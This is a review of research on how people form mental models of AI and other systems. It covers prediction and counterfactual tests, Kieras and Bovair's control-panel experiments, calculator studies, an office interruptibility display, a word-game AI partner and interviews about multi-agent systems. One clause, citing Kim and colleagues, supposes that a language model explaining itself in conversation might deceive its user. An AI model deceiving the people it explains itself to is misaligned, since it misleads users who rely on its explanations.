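# Do users understand the AI systems they work with? Intelligibility and mental models in human–AI collaboration

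## What it means to understand a machine learning system

A machine learning system is a computer program that derives its rules from examples. Developers give an algorithm past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm fits a formula, or a network of numerical weights, that reproduces those outcomes as closely as possible. Banks use such systems to score credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and factories to flag faults. In many of these settings, a person sees the output and makes the final decision. That person eventually forms ideas about what the system responds to, when to trust it, and what would change its answer. Researchers who study intelligibility and mental models examine these ideas, and they have to consider that someone may work easily with a system for years and still be wrong about it.

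### Mental models

A mental model, a concept from cognitive psychology, is a person's internal representation of a system, used to predict what the system will do and decide how to act. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) draw on Philip Johnson-Laird's 1983 account, in which people reason by building internal models of the world that need not be complete or made of rules. Even without an explanation, users of AI form a mental model from what they observe during use, as Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why*. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model lets the user interpret the system, predict its behavior, simulate it mentally and know its limits.

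A mistaken mental model can do damage without any obvious sign. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a 2027 workshop by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent (an AI system that reads and edits files on its own) cannot open the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. That user may send confidential data to an outside company.

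A user's mental model of a system can be functional (knowledge of what the system does and how to use it), structural (knowledge of how it works inside), or both. The distinction is older than machine learning, and psychologists first tested it on simple devices.

### A clerk, a model and four forms of explanation

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, illustrates the terms. A bank clerk uses a model to screen loan applications. The model adds 10 points for every 1,000 euros of monthly income and 4 for every year in the current job. It subtracts 2 points for every 100 euros of monthly debt payments and 2 for every 1,000 euros borrowed. It returns "approve" if the total is at least 10 points and "reject" otherwise. The output is right in 80 of 100 cases, meaning it matches whether the borrower repays the loan or, after a rejection, would have repaid it.

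One applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, has been in the job for one year, pays 200 euros a month on debts and wants to borrow 9,000 euros. The points add up to 24 + 4 − 4 − 18 = 6, so the model returns "reject". The clerk's functional model covers the entry form, the two possible answers and what to do after each. Her structural model, if she has one, covers the points, the threshold and the fact that no field records the applicant's type of job.

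An explanation is information that the interface shows with an output to say why the system produced it. Four forms recur in the research.

- Feature weights give each field's contribution: income +24, time in job +4, debts −4, loan −18.
- Similar cases are past applications with nearly the same figures, shown with their outcomes.
- A counterfactual names a change that would reverse the output. Here a loan of 7,000 euros would do it, and so would one more year in the job, since either brings the sum to exactly 10.
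- A written rationale puts the reasons into prose: the loan is large for this income, and the applicant started the job only recently.

For this model, the weights are the whole calculation. A neural network has no such sum, and the feature weights that methods such as LIME and SHAP produce for it only approximate what it computes. Weld and Bansal (2018) argue in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that a simple explanation of a complex model necessarily differs from how the model operates, and that the user cannot easily tell whether the explanation hides something important. Written rationales carry the further risk of sounding plausible for more than one result. The sentence about the large loan and the recent job contains no threshold, so it would read just as well beside an application that scored 12.

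Large language models also allow explanation by conversation, in which the user asks follow-up questions and the system adapts to what the user seems to know. Kim and colleagues argue for this approach but acknowledge two drawbacks. A conversation doesn't produce a fixed explanation that several people can inspect and agree on, unless the system writes a summary at the end, and the approach is poorly suited to high-stakes work if the model might deceive.

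Whatever the form, the aim is intelligibility, the degree to which a given user can work out what a system does, why, and what it would do in other circumstances. The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" overlap with it. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) tie "interpretability" to how a model reached a decision and "explainability" to why, and they note that other authors use the two inconsistently. Intelligibility depends on the user. The points table is intelligible to a clerk who knows what counts as a debt payment, but much less so to one who does not.

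### Four tests

After two years the clerk handles sixty applications a day. She knows every screen, she knows which rejections the applicant will dispute, and she would say that she understands the system. This may be procedural familiarity, which is fluency in operating a system, and comfort with it, without the ability to predict it in new cases. Verifiable understanding is knowledge of a system that shows in correct answers about cases the user has not been shown. Four requests tell them apart:

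1. Predict the output on a new application.
2. Say how the output changes if one field changes.
3. Name the kind of case in which the model errs.
4. Do any of this once the explanation is gone.

She sees a new applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month, has been in the job for three years, has no debts and is asking for 20,000 euros. The model usually approves people with good salaries and steady jobs, so she predicts "approve". The sum is 30 + 12 − 40 = 2, and the model returns "reject". Researchers call this kind of prediction forward simulation. If the model approves 70 of 100 applications, a person who always answers "approve" scores 70 per cent without knowing anything about how the model works. A person who gives her own opinion of the applicant will also agree with the model on every application that both judge correctly. A useful test therefore includes cases where the output differs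 from both the model's usual answer and common sense.

If the same applicant had asked for 16,000 euros, the model would have approved the loan with a score of exactly 10 points. The clerk has never changed a field to see what happens, so she has to guess. Predicting how a changed input would affect the output is called counterfactual simulation, and together with forward simulation it makes up a simulation test. Weld and Bansal base their definition of intelligibility on it. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. They note that anyone who can compute the output can also compute the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. A clerk may know that every extra 1,000 euros lowers the score by 2 points without knowing whether an application will be approved. Weld and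 Bansal still prefer the what-if criterion because explaining an event means saying what would have happened without its cause. The criterion also suits large models. Nobody can add up thousands of word weights in a text classifier, but anyone can look up one weight and say what removing that word would do.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, uses a recent version of the question. The respondent learns that some features have changed and says whether the prediction will be higher, lower or similar, where "similar" means a shift of less than 5 per cent. The respondent is a language model instructed to answer as a person with little statistical background, so its answers are at best a stand-in for what people would say.

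For the third test, suppose that 25 of every 100 applicants are seasonal workers. They change employer every year, so they collect few points for time in the job, but most of them repay. The model is right on 10 of these 25 and on 70 of the other 75. Its error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong, mostly separates seasonal workers from other applicants. The clerk knows that the model is right on 80 of 100 applicants but has never noticed which ones it gets wrong. The figure alone is of little use to her, because if she overrules 20 outputs at random, she will on average reverse 16 right ones and correct 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 right.

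If instead she decides the seasonal applications herself and gets 20 of the 25 right, the total rises to 90. If she would get 75 of 100 right without the model, this is complementary performance, meaning that the person and system together do better than either does alone. She achieves it through appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is overreliance, and a clerk who accepts everything makes this mistake in 20 of 100 applications.

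Weld and Bansal retell a real medical case that shows how a person can name a model's error. Rich Caruana and colleagues had trained a model to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia, using a type of model that lets a doctor see the effect of each feature. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma, probably because they had received prompt and aggressive treatment, which the data did not record. The model was highly accurate on the test data, but a physician who saw the asthma term could tell that it would endanger patients with asthma who had not yet received that treatment.

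In the last test, the clerk works without the screen that shows the points table. With the table in front of her, she can pass the first two tests by addition, which shows that she can read a table. If she always has the table at work and never needs to remember the weights, testing her with it is a reasonable way to measure how well she and the table perform together. But a claim about her mental model needs a test without the table, because her mental model is what she has left when the table is missing or when the bank installs a model that comes without one.

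The fluent clerk fails all four, and she has little chance to find out at work because she accepts the model's outputs and four in five are right.

### What there is to understand

To name the seasonal workers, the clerk has to understand more than the model. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish three mental models that a decision-maker needs. The first covers the task domain, which for the clerk includes how income and employment relate to repayment. The second covers the system's information processing, meaning how it turns inputs into recommendations and when these are reliable. The third, which they call complementarity awareness, covers where the person's judgement is better and where the system's is.

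They illustrate it with an engineer who receives an alert about a production line. She knows that a sudden drop in temperature followed by a slow rise set it off, and that in winter this pattern usually means an open window, so she trusts her own judgement and dismisses the alert. The framework is conceptual, and experiments have yet to test its propositions about how each mental model develops (through context for the data, transparency about the reasoning and feedback on performance). The separation is still useful because a user can be right about where the model errs but wrong about her own ability. If the clerk took over the 25 seasonal applications and was right on only 8, the total would be 78, below the 80 she gets by accepting everything.

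*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defines part of this mathematically. Let f(X) be the correct answer for an input X and g(X) the model's output. The model's error z(X) is 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree. A person has an approximation of each of these three functions, and the closer the approximation is to the function, the better the person understands it. In a yes-or-no task, a person who sees the model's output knows whether it is wrong if and only if they know the correct answer.

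Their main result concerns explanations derived from g alone, which is how most existing methods produce them. Such an explanation can improve a person's grasp of g, but it cannot improve their grasp of f or z without some assumption about what they already know of the task. The points table shows the clerk that a year in the job is worth 4 points, but she has to know from elsewhere that seasonal workers repay. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled how far participants could draw on intuitions about the task. Participants agreed with the predictions more often when they could not draw on such intuitions, and also when an explanation matched what they already believed. Chen and colleagues describe these findings as support for the theory, not as direct proof of the theorems. The result still allows people to learn about f from feedback on which loans were repaid,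 because that feedback contains information about f that no explanation of g does.

### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, or knowing that, which a person can put into words, and enabledness, or knowing how, the ability to do or decide something. Each ranges from shallow to deep, so procedural knowledge need not be the lesser kind. Native English speakers, for example, choose correctly between "I work" and "I am working" in sentences they have never seen before, but cannot say why. A foreign learner may know the rule perfectly but fail to apply it in conversation, which psychologists call inert knowledge.

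If the test of understanding is how someone handles unseen cases, the native speaker understands something and the tongue-tied learner has yet to show it. A clerk who has watched thousands of varied outputs might also predict new ones well without ever having heard of points. Her understanding would be verifiable, even though she could not write it down. Procedural familiarity is a lesser achievement because it covers only the routine. Buschmeier and colleagues draw much the same distinction between shallow enabledness, which is the ability to repeat known steps in a known setting, and deep enabledness, which is the ability to adapt to new ones. They doubt that anyone can have the deepest skill in complex tasks without comprehension, and they think each helps the other develop. In their loan example, a bank client who knows nothing about lending asks the system what-if questions about income,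 amount and term. The client discovers that small changes to several fields can affect the decision more than a large change to one, and learns to predict the decision.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses a looser standard, adopted from Speith and colleagues, under which a person understands something if they have one or several abilities related to understanding, ranging from recognising content to designing it. The fluent clerk recognises the content of every screen, so on a generous reading she meets it. Answering correctly on unseen cases is a stricter test, but it does not require eloquence. The third test should not depend on words alone either, because a clerk who cannot name the seasonal workers, but reliably puts their applications aside for a second look, knows something about the error boundary.

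People's reports of their own understanding are weaker evidence. Buschmeier and colleagues expect people to judge their comprehension less accurately than their abilities. They cite research on dental training in which supervisors watch how students move to look into a patient's mouth, because students may claim to understand a procedure when their posture shows they do not.

### Which studies reach which test

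Researchers study mental models in very different ways. Sanchez, who has reviewed 88 empirical studies, and colleagues list interviews, open questions, thinking aloud, teaching back, rating scales, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting. A drawing shows what someone believes about a system, while a prediction test also compares that belief with what the system does. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that measured understanding by behaviour and found that every measure concerned the correct answer, the model's output or the model's error.

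| Kind of study | What participants do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with simple devices | Operate a device, with or without an account of its workings | Whether a structural model helps in use; no machine learning involved |
| Interviews, self-ratings, field studies | Describe the system or rate their own understanding | What people believe; none of the four tests directly |
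| Prediction tests | State the output on new or altered inputs | The first and second tests |
| Teaching experiments | Learn how the system works, then use or predict it | The first and second tests, if the cases are new |
| Experiments on learning where the system fails | Work with the system and see outcomes | The third test |
| Decision experiments | Decide with the output and an explanation in view | The third test, indirectly, through reliance and accuracy |
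| Experiments on interface design and decision time | Decide with different screens, against the clock | What an interface costs or saves; no test by itself |
| Comparisons of users | Do the same task with different training or domain knowledge | For whom a result on any test holds |
| Tests after the AI is taken away | Answer or decide without help | The fourth test, if the questions concern the system |

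The condition in the last row matters because a study that has people do the task without the AI measures their knowledge of the task domain, which can improve even if they understand the system no better than before. In decision experiments, accuracy can also rise without better understanding. If a clerk is right in 75 of 100 cases alone and the model is right in 80, she gains five points by accepting every output, but she could still fail all four tests.

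## Experiments with simple devices: does knowing how it works help?

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) asked whether people operate a device better when they have a structural model of it, meaning knowledge of what goes on inside. They saw equally strong intuitions that this knowledge helps and that it makes no difference, since most people can dial an overseas number without any idea of how a telephone exchange works. They therefore built a device on which they could compare people with and without the knowledge.

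### A control panel, with and without a diagram

The device was a panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people learned the steps by rote. Another twenty first studied a block diagram and a short text that described the panel as the weapons control of the starship in *Star Trek*. In this account, power flows from the ship through an energy booster into two accumulators, one main and one secondary. The selector determines which accumulator feeds the weapon (the "phaser bank"), and each accumulator has its own firing button. One light comes on if the booster is working and another if the main accumulator is working, but the secondary accumulator has no light. This group had to answer every question on a quiz correctly before continuing.

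Both groups received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults. Participants moved on from each procedure after performing it from memory three times in a row without a mistake. The experimenters then removed the diagram and tested everyone on the same day and again about a week later.

| Measure (Kieras and Bovair, first experiment) | Rote group | Model group |
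|---|---|---|
| Mean time to learn one procedure | 270 s | 194 s |
| Mean errors per procedure during teaching | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Correct procedures, all tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcut used where one existed, after a week | 16% | 48% |
| Mean time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 s | 16.8 s |

The model group saved learning time mainly on three of the ten procedures, the first one and the two that introduced a dead accumulator. In those two, the operator has to switch to the other accumulator. The rote group needed 390 and 380 seconds to learn them, while the model group needed 183 and 137. Someone who knows there are two accumulators can guess what to do when one fails, but without the diagram the procedure is another string of arbitrary steps to memorise.

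The shortcuts are better evidence of understanding, because nobody had taught them. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put needless steps into four of the fault procedures. For example, if the booster's light stays off after the power comes on, no energy can reach the weapon, so the operator can report the fault immediately. The procedure they taught still required selecting an accumulator and pressing its button. A week later, when the command was to fire from the main accumulator, the model group skipped these steps in 72 per cent of cases and the rote group in 32 per cent.

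People took 1,141 seconds on average to learn the diagram and pass the quiz. This saved them about 760 seconds during training, so overall they finished more than six minutes behind people who had not learned the diagram. In the tests they were about 3.2 seconds faster per run, and at that rate they would need about 120 more runs to make up the time.

The model group also did badly on one fault that the diagram should have made easy. The main accumulator's light is on but the weapon does not fire, which means that the weapon itself has failed and the secondary accumulator cannot help. After a week, only 11 per cent of the model group and 21 per cent of the rote group handled this correctly. Most people in both groups tried the other accumulator anyway, apparently because they had merged the fault procedures into a single rule. Evidently, people do not always infer a step even when they have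 the knowledge to do so. The model group was also more likely to give up without pressing a firing button, which accounted for 28 per cent of their errors but only 5 per cent of the rote group's. Kieras and Bovair concluded that the story had not simply motivated people to do better at everything, and that a device model can make some aspects of performance worse.

### Inferring steps that nobody taught

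They explained the overall benefit by saying that the diagram let people work out the procedures and reconstruct them if they forgot a detail. In a second experiment, ten students had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. Five had learned the device model, and the diagram stayed on display throughout, so the experiment tested their reasoning with the diagram in view rather than their memory of it.

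All five students with the model began with the main accumulator and needed 7.4 actions on average to succeed, where the minimum was 7. Four of the five students without the model began with the secondary accumulator and took an average of 26 actions, where 5 would have been enough. The experimenters then introduced the eight faults. On the first round, students with the model tried 9.2 actions per fault and the others 23.1. The first group explained their actions by saying where the power was going. The second worked from left to right or tried every combination, and some suspected that the panel was random or that the experimenters were changing the rules. But by their last round the two groups were almost equal, at 8.4 and 8.2 actions. The second group had arrived at the same procedures by trial and error, with much more effort.

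The lesson had combined an exciting story, some general principles and the specific connections, and any of these might have helped. Kieras (1984) separated them in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, an experiment with 30 people. One group studied the connections without the story, so the weapon became a "pulser" and the text gave no reason for any component. Another group read about antimatter and energy storage and passed a test on it, but learned nothing about which control sat on which path. A third group received both the story and the connections, and a fourth received neither. People who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions on average, with or without the story, while people who did not know them needed 21.0. The story and the physics had no significant effect, but a small benefit could have gone undetected because the two groups without the connections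 had only five members each. Those groups averaged 17.7 actions with the story and 24.3 without it.

Kieras also wrote a computer program that contained only the connections and some general rules about the flow of power. The program worked out the operating procedures, and the amount of inference it needed before each action helped to predict how long people paused before the same action.

The inner workings that people learned, including the accumulators, were fictitious. A laboratory computer read the switches and turned on the lights. The account still helped because the connections it described matched the behaviour of the lights. It didn't have to be true, as long as people could derive correct predictions from it.

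Kieras and Bovair concluded from these results that knowing how a device works helps only when users need a step they have not been taught, or have forgotten, and can infer it from what they know. The knowledge can therefore be superficial and incomplete, provided it covers the mechanisms the user's goal depends on. They expected it to help when someone learns an unfamiliar device, looks for a fault, pursues a new goal or wants a faster method. It adds nothing to a short, well-practised routine such as dialling a telephone number.

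### Routine and novel problems on a calculator

In a 1983 study, Halasz and Moran taught one group of students step-by-step sequences for standard calculations on a calculator, and gave another group an account of the calculator's internal registers and its stack. A stack is a pile of stored numbers in which an arithmetic key usually combines the two most recent. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review from the late 1980s, the groups performed identically on standard problems, but the group with the model did better on novel ones. The model helps with a calculation such as (3 + 4) × (5 + 6) because a student who knows about the stack can infer that it will hold the first sum while she works out the second, so she does not have to write the first one down. For 3 + 4 alone, a memorised sequence of keys works just as well.

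The same review describes an experiment in which Schlager and Ogden (1986) taught students to write database queries. A mental model and a set of methods both sped up learning for the types of query they covered, but students had difficulty with other types. A model evidently helps with new cases only as far as it applies to them. The review also reports that Kieras and Bovair's device model brought no benefit over rote learning, but their own measurements contradict this.

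Richard Young's distinction between surrogates and mappings, also from 1983 and also based on calculators, helps to explain the pattern. A mapping connects each task with the actions that accomplish it, such as the keys to press to add two numbers. It is a kind of functional model, and it is sufficient for the tasks it covers. A surrogate is an imagined mechanism that gives the same output as the device for every input, though the device may work in a completely different way. A person with a surrogate can work out what an unfamiliar sequence of keys will do, but cannot say why the real device behaves that way. By this definition, the starship diagram was close to a surrogate for the panel. Young found it very hard to construct an adequate surrogate even for a pocket calculator, and the review questions whether people ever have one.

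### What users believe when nobody teaches them

Most users receive no diagram and have to rely on what they notice. In 1983, Donald Norman described the resulting mental models as incomplete, unstable over time and superstitious. Some of the learners he watched pressed a calculator's clear key several times when once would have been enough. The extra presses did no harm, so using the calculator gave them no reason to stop.

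Practice does not necessarily remove such errors. *Psychology of calculator languages* (Mayer and Bayman, 1981) described how novices and experts differ in their ideas of what happens inside a four-function calculator. In an early form of prediction test, students predicted the results of key sequences, and they disagreed even though all of them were experienced users. For the keys 2, +, 3, +, some expected the display to show 5 as soon as the 3 was pressed, because they believed that a calculator evaluates an expression at each number key. Others expected the 5 after the second plus sign, and a third group thought that nothing happens until the equals key. At most one of these beliefs can be right for a given calculator, but all three give the correct answer to 2 + 3 =, so routine sums don't expose the differences and people can keep a wrong belief through years of ordinary use.

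Ben-Ari (1999) found something similar in experienced but non-professional users of a word processor. Their mental models were superficial, and they relied heavily on trial and error, even for problems that could not be solved that way. Practice had made them familiar with procedures but had not by itself given them verifiable understanding. He concluded that teachers should explain a conceptual model explicitly. Yeshno and Ben-Ari (2001) later reported in *Salvation for Bricoleurs* that teaching such a model can improve both performance and understanding.

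### From the panel to a trained model

None of these devices learned from data, and the panel is an especially favourable case because it has a handful of settings, its components either work or fail, and its connections never change. A lesson of about twenty minutes can therefore cover everything the operator needs. The clerk's loan model is nearly as simple, but a large neural network has no short list of states, and the effect of one input can depend on many others. Nobody can draw a diagram that would let a user work out the network's output in every new case, and an update may invalidate what the user has already learned. Sanchez and colleagues still cite Kieras and Bovair, among others, for the claim that understanding a system's inner mechanisms can improve performance, learning and retention. They also describe generative and agentic AI as adaptive and opaque by design, and treat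 the effect on mental models as an open question.

The inference condition can still apply to learned systems, because it concerns the relation between what people know and what they have to work out. It suggests that relevance will matter more than depth for these systems too. For most of a user's decisions, knowing that a language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word is about as useful as the antimatter physics was to people at the panel. Knowing which fields a credit model receives, or which files a coding agent can open, is more like knowing the panel's connections. The user who trusts .gitignore to keep confidential files from an agent could infer that she needs another safeguard if she knew that the agent can still open them. Ordinary software around the model usually controls such access, so this part of an AI system still resembles a panel.

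A short lesson is much less likely to provide a full surrogate. Young had difficulty constructing one even for a pocket calculator, so users of a large network can hope only for a partial one, which predicts the output correctly over some range of inputs. Outside that range they will still draw inferences, and some will be wrong. This happened to people who thought of a word processor as a typewriter. The character keys behaved as they expected, but the backspace and return keys often did not.

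The panel's operator could also see whether she had achieved her goal, a flashing light. The clerk's goal is to approve loans that borrowers will repay, and the theoretical result of Chen and colleagues implies that knowing how the model works is not enough for her to tell when its output is wrong. Trial and error worked for the students without the diagram because the panel responded immediately, but it is a poor substitute for the clerk because a loan may take years to go bad and a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay.

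If Halasz and Moran had set only standard problems in their calculator study, they would have concluded that explaining the stack was useless. An experiment that teaches people how an AI system works and then tests them only on routine cases could miss a benefit in the same way.

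## Interviews, self-ratings and field studies of how mental models form

Mayer and Bayman could check their students' beliefs about a calculator by asking what the display would show, because they already knew which beliefs were likely to matter. Researchers who study a machine learning system seldom know this in advance, so they first have to get users to express what they think, which they call eliciting the mental model. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, they usually use structured interviews or ask people what they are thinking while they work on another task.

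### What each method takes for granted

Interviews can reveal a mental model only if people had one before the interviewer asked and can put it into words. A cooperative participant may invent an account of the system on the spot, which will look the same in the transcript as a long-held belief. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1986 experiment in which Borgman found that users of an information retrieval system could describe how to carry out a task more easily than they could describe the system. Functional models may therefore be easier to report than structural ones. The paper also cites Norman's view that asking people about their models is less reliable than collecting data while they perform a task or solve a problem.

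In thinking aloud, which follows Norman's advice, participants say what is going through their minds as they use the system. This depends on their noticing the reasoning they act on, so they won't mention habits that no longer need thought. Having to talk may also change how they work. In teach-back, the participant explains the system to the researcher as if to a newcomer. This exposes gaps that a shorter answer would hide, but the researcher has to decide whether the participant didn't know a missing step or thought it too obvious to mention.

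Drawings work well for showing what people believe about a system's parts and how they connect. Sunok Lee and Sangsu Lee used them in 2022 to study how people picture the surroundings of conversational agents such as Alexa. Probabilities and systems that change as they learn are harder to draw. Card sorting, in which people group prepared cards, can show which functions of a car's driver assistance a driver thinks belong together, though not why. Questionnaires are cheap to run, and their answers are easy to compare across hundreds of people, but they cover only beliefs that the researchers have thought of.

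Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) systematically reviewed the 88 studies mentioned earlier and found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of their research community than on any theory of mental models. This was especially true of research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. Two studies may therefore report different mental models partly because one used interviews and the other a rating scale. The review offers nine guidelines meant to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and make their results easier to compare, but still lists whether results can be meaningfully compared across studies as an open question.

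The review also found that researchers elicit mental models for two purposes. Some evaluate what people believe about one particular system, while others ask about a whole class, such as voice assistants, to bring out people's everyday theories of it. Researchers can test how well participants understand a particular system by comparing their beliefs with what it does, but they can't check an everyday theory of "AI agents" this way because it isn't about any single system.

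### Six weeks outside a manager's door

People have expectations of an AI system before they use it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes these early mental models, which rest mostly on prior beliefs, from those people hold after using the system. To see how the early models change, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly, as Tullio and colleagues did in a university's human resources department.

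Their system estimated whether a manager could be interrupted. Over three months, it prompted four managers once an hour to report how interruptible they were. A statistical model for each manager then learned to predict these reports from keyboard and mouse activity, on-screen window events, nearby wireless access points and sound. The models were 93.8 to 98.2 per cent accurate in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. A screen outside each office showed the current estimate as a colour between red and green. The researchers stopped training the models at this point so that they could compare people's beliefs with a system that stayed the same.

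Eight office workers who reported to these managers and knew no programming gave one interview before the screens went up and four more about a week apart. In the later interviews they listed what they thought the system sensed, said which inputs mattered most, explained how it combined them, and applied this account to occasions when they had noticed or used a display. Half of them saw only the colour, while the other half also saw an explanation showing up to three features that contributed most to the estimate at that moment.

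Participants' beliefs about the inputs improved somewhat because they ruled out wrong candidates, without learning about new ones. They correctly named an average of 2.1 inputs in the first week and 2.0 in the last, but they named fewer inputs altogether, so a larger share of their lists was right. Their reasons were not always good. One participant correctly dropped cameras from the list, but on the grounds that they would be "too Big Brother". Another dropped sound because the display had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office. This sensible observation led her to the wrong conclusion, since the presence of talking was important in all four models.

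The explanation made no significant difference to any of this. When participants in that group learned of a new input from the display, they had nearly always forgotten it by the next interview, except for sound. Before the study, people had judged whether a manager was free by checking whether the door was open, listening for voices and sometimes looking at the online calendar. Talking was thus already a familiar cue, unlike a change of window focus. The calendar also remained one of the inputs that participants most often attributed to the system, although the system never used it.

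Beliefs about how the system turned inputs into an estimate hardly changed. Two people thought it worked through a fixed series of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the manager was on the phone. Two others thought it recognised the manager's current activity and looked up its place in a list of priorities. Three believed it compared current activity with a pattern or average from the training period. This was the closest to the truth, and two of the three had seen no explanation. Everyone kept the same basic structure from one interview to the next, though they sometimes added or removed an input, or added a special rule to account for an odd observation.

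The eighth participant believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand, using something like a remote control. This person was in the group that saw the features, and thought they were reasons the manager gave for choosing the colour. When the interviewer asked why the display might be red while the manager was free, the participant suggested that she had finished her work but hadn't yet pressed the key. Someone who believes this can explain away any error the system makes. The interview revealed this belief, but a questionnaire about sensors would probably not have mentioned a remote control.

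Tullio and colleagues suggest that the features were too low-level to correct such ideas, because the display gave no information about how the features related to one another or to the training period. People may also have had little need to work out how the display arrived at its estimate, since they could listen when a door was open. They completed 43 short surveys at the doors and reported in only 9 of them that they had relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt.

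The researchers took the stability of the accounts as a sign that their interviews were reliable, since participants had to describe the whole model afresh each time. But participants may have remembered what they had said the week before. Several expressed little confidence in their own account at the end, so a stable account need not reflect a firm belief. With eight participants and one kind of system, the study can't establish how common each belief is, but it does show that people can still misunderstand the basic mechanism after weeks of daily exposure, even with an explanation on display.

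### Players and their partner

Feedback at the office doors was sparse and ambiguous, whereas a word game gives players the answer within minutes. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020), Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues used such a game to study what people come to believe about an AI partner. The partner, WordBot, was a neural network trained first on word associations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful play. WordBot gave one-word hints, and the player had to guess the target word.

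To judge whether players were right about WordBot, the researchers needed a correct account of how it behaved, and they could not get this from its design alone. WordBot had access to a knowledge base with plenty of facts about Paris, but its hints for the target "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". A player who knew about the knowledge base might have expected much better hints. The researchers therefore combined what they knew of the design with an analysis of hints from actual games. Their account covers global behaviour, knowledge distribution and local behaviour. Global behaviour is how WordBot plays over one or more games, such as whether it retains information from earlier rounds. Knowledge distribution is the information it has about different subjects, and local behaviour is how it produces a single hint, such as a synonym or an antonym.

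Eleven people recruited from IBM first played while thinking aloud, alone or in pairs. Of 100 remarks related to their mental models, 18 were about moves they had not expected. Some players kept finding justifications for hints that were clearly useless. Others blamed WordBot at once and were slow to consider that they had misunderstood it, for instance when it gave an antonym. Players often revised their ideas when the game revealed the target word. The displays in the human resources department never revealed the correct answer in this way.

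In the second study, 89 people recruited online played five or ten rounds and then answered a survey about WordBot. The researchers split them into two groups at the median number of wins. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement.

| Survey item (Gero and colleagues) | WordBot's actual behaviour | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints to the player's guesses | Rarely | 3.9 | 4.6 |
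| Remembers earlier rounds | Never | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Knows about pop culture | No | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Knows about geography | A little (35% of hints bad) | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Knows about food and cooking | Fairly well (11% of hints bad) | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Gives many synonyms | 29% of hints | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Gives many antonyms | 11% of hints | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The differences on guesses, memory and antonyms were statistically significant. Gero and colleagues conclude that people who won more often had more accurate mental models, and that losers overestimated what WordBot could do. Overestimating WordBot could plausibly lead to losses, because a player who thinks it responds to guesses will read the next hint as a comment on the last wrong guess and search in the wrong place.

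The survey can't establish that this happened, because nobody assigned players to an accurate or an inaccurate model. The losers' averages are also higher on all seven items, including the one about food, where agreement was closer to the truth. People who tend to agree with survey statements would produce some of the same pattern, whatever they believed about memory or antonyms. It is clearer that players who had played ten rounds answered no differently from those who had played five. As with Ben-Ari's word-processor users, more practice did not by itself produce a better mental model, although five extra rounds is not much.

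Game records could supplement such surveys. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that people's moves can reveal parts of their mental models that they don't consciously report. If a player always chooses the next guess as though the new hint were a reply to the previous guess, this suggests that the player believes the AI is responding to them, even if their survey answers differ. A single move is usually compatible with several beliefs, so moves and players' own accounts are more informative together.

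### Teams of experts and building sites

Researchers now study systems that do much more than WordBot, which did one thing and whose makers could list its behaviors. Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, describe the frustration people feel when their experience of chatbots and voice assistants doesn't match their expectations. Brachman and co-authors (2025) examined what users know, and want to know, about an agentic chatbot, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

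For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who built and used multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task and pass results to one another. The participants worked with software frameworks such as AutoGen, Semantic Kernel and TaskWeaver, and eight of them had technical jobs. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers diagrammed the concepts in each person's answers as a cognitive map, then looked for themes across the maps.

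The participants often explained these systems by analogy with familiar things. Several described a team of experts, with one agent as product manager and another as engineer. Others thought of dividing a large task into parts, or described agents as having a personality and a memory. A few described each agent as a small software function with a single input and a predictable output. The study also reports comparisons with a building site, a firm with a front and a back office, and a personal shopping assistant, but all three came from the same participant. Its four illustrated metaphors therefore show the range of ideas but give little evidence of how many people share each one.

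Such comparisons do not fit neatly into the division between functional and structural models. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found the same in their review, where studies of AI also dealt with analogical models, which treat the system as a version of something familiar, and anthropomorphic models, which treat it as a kind of person. An analogy, such as earlier users' view of the word processor as a typewriter, gives the right prediction only where the two things behave alike.

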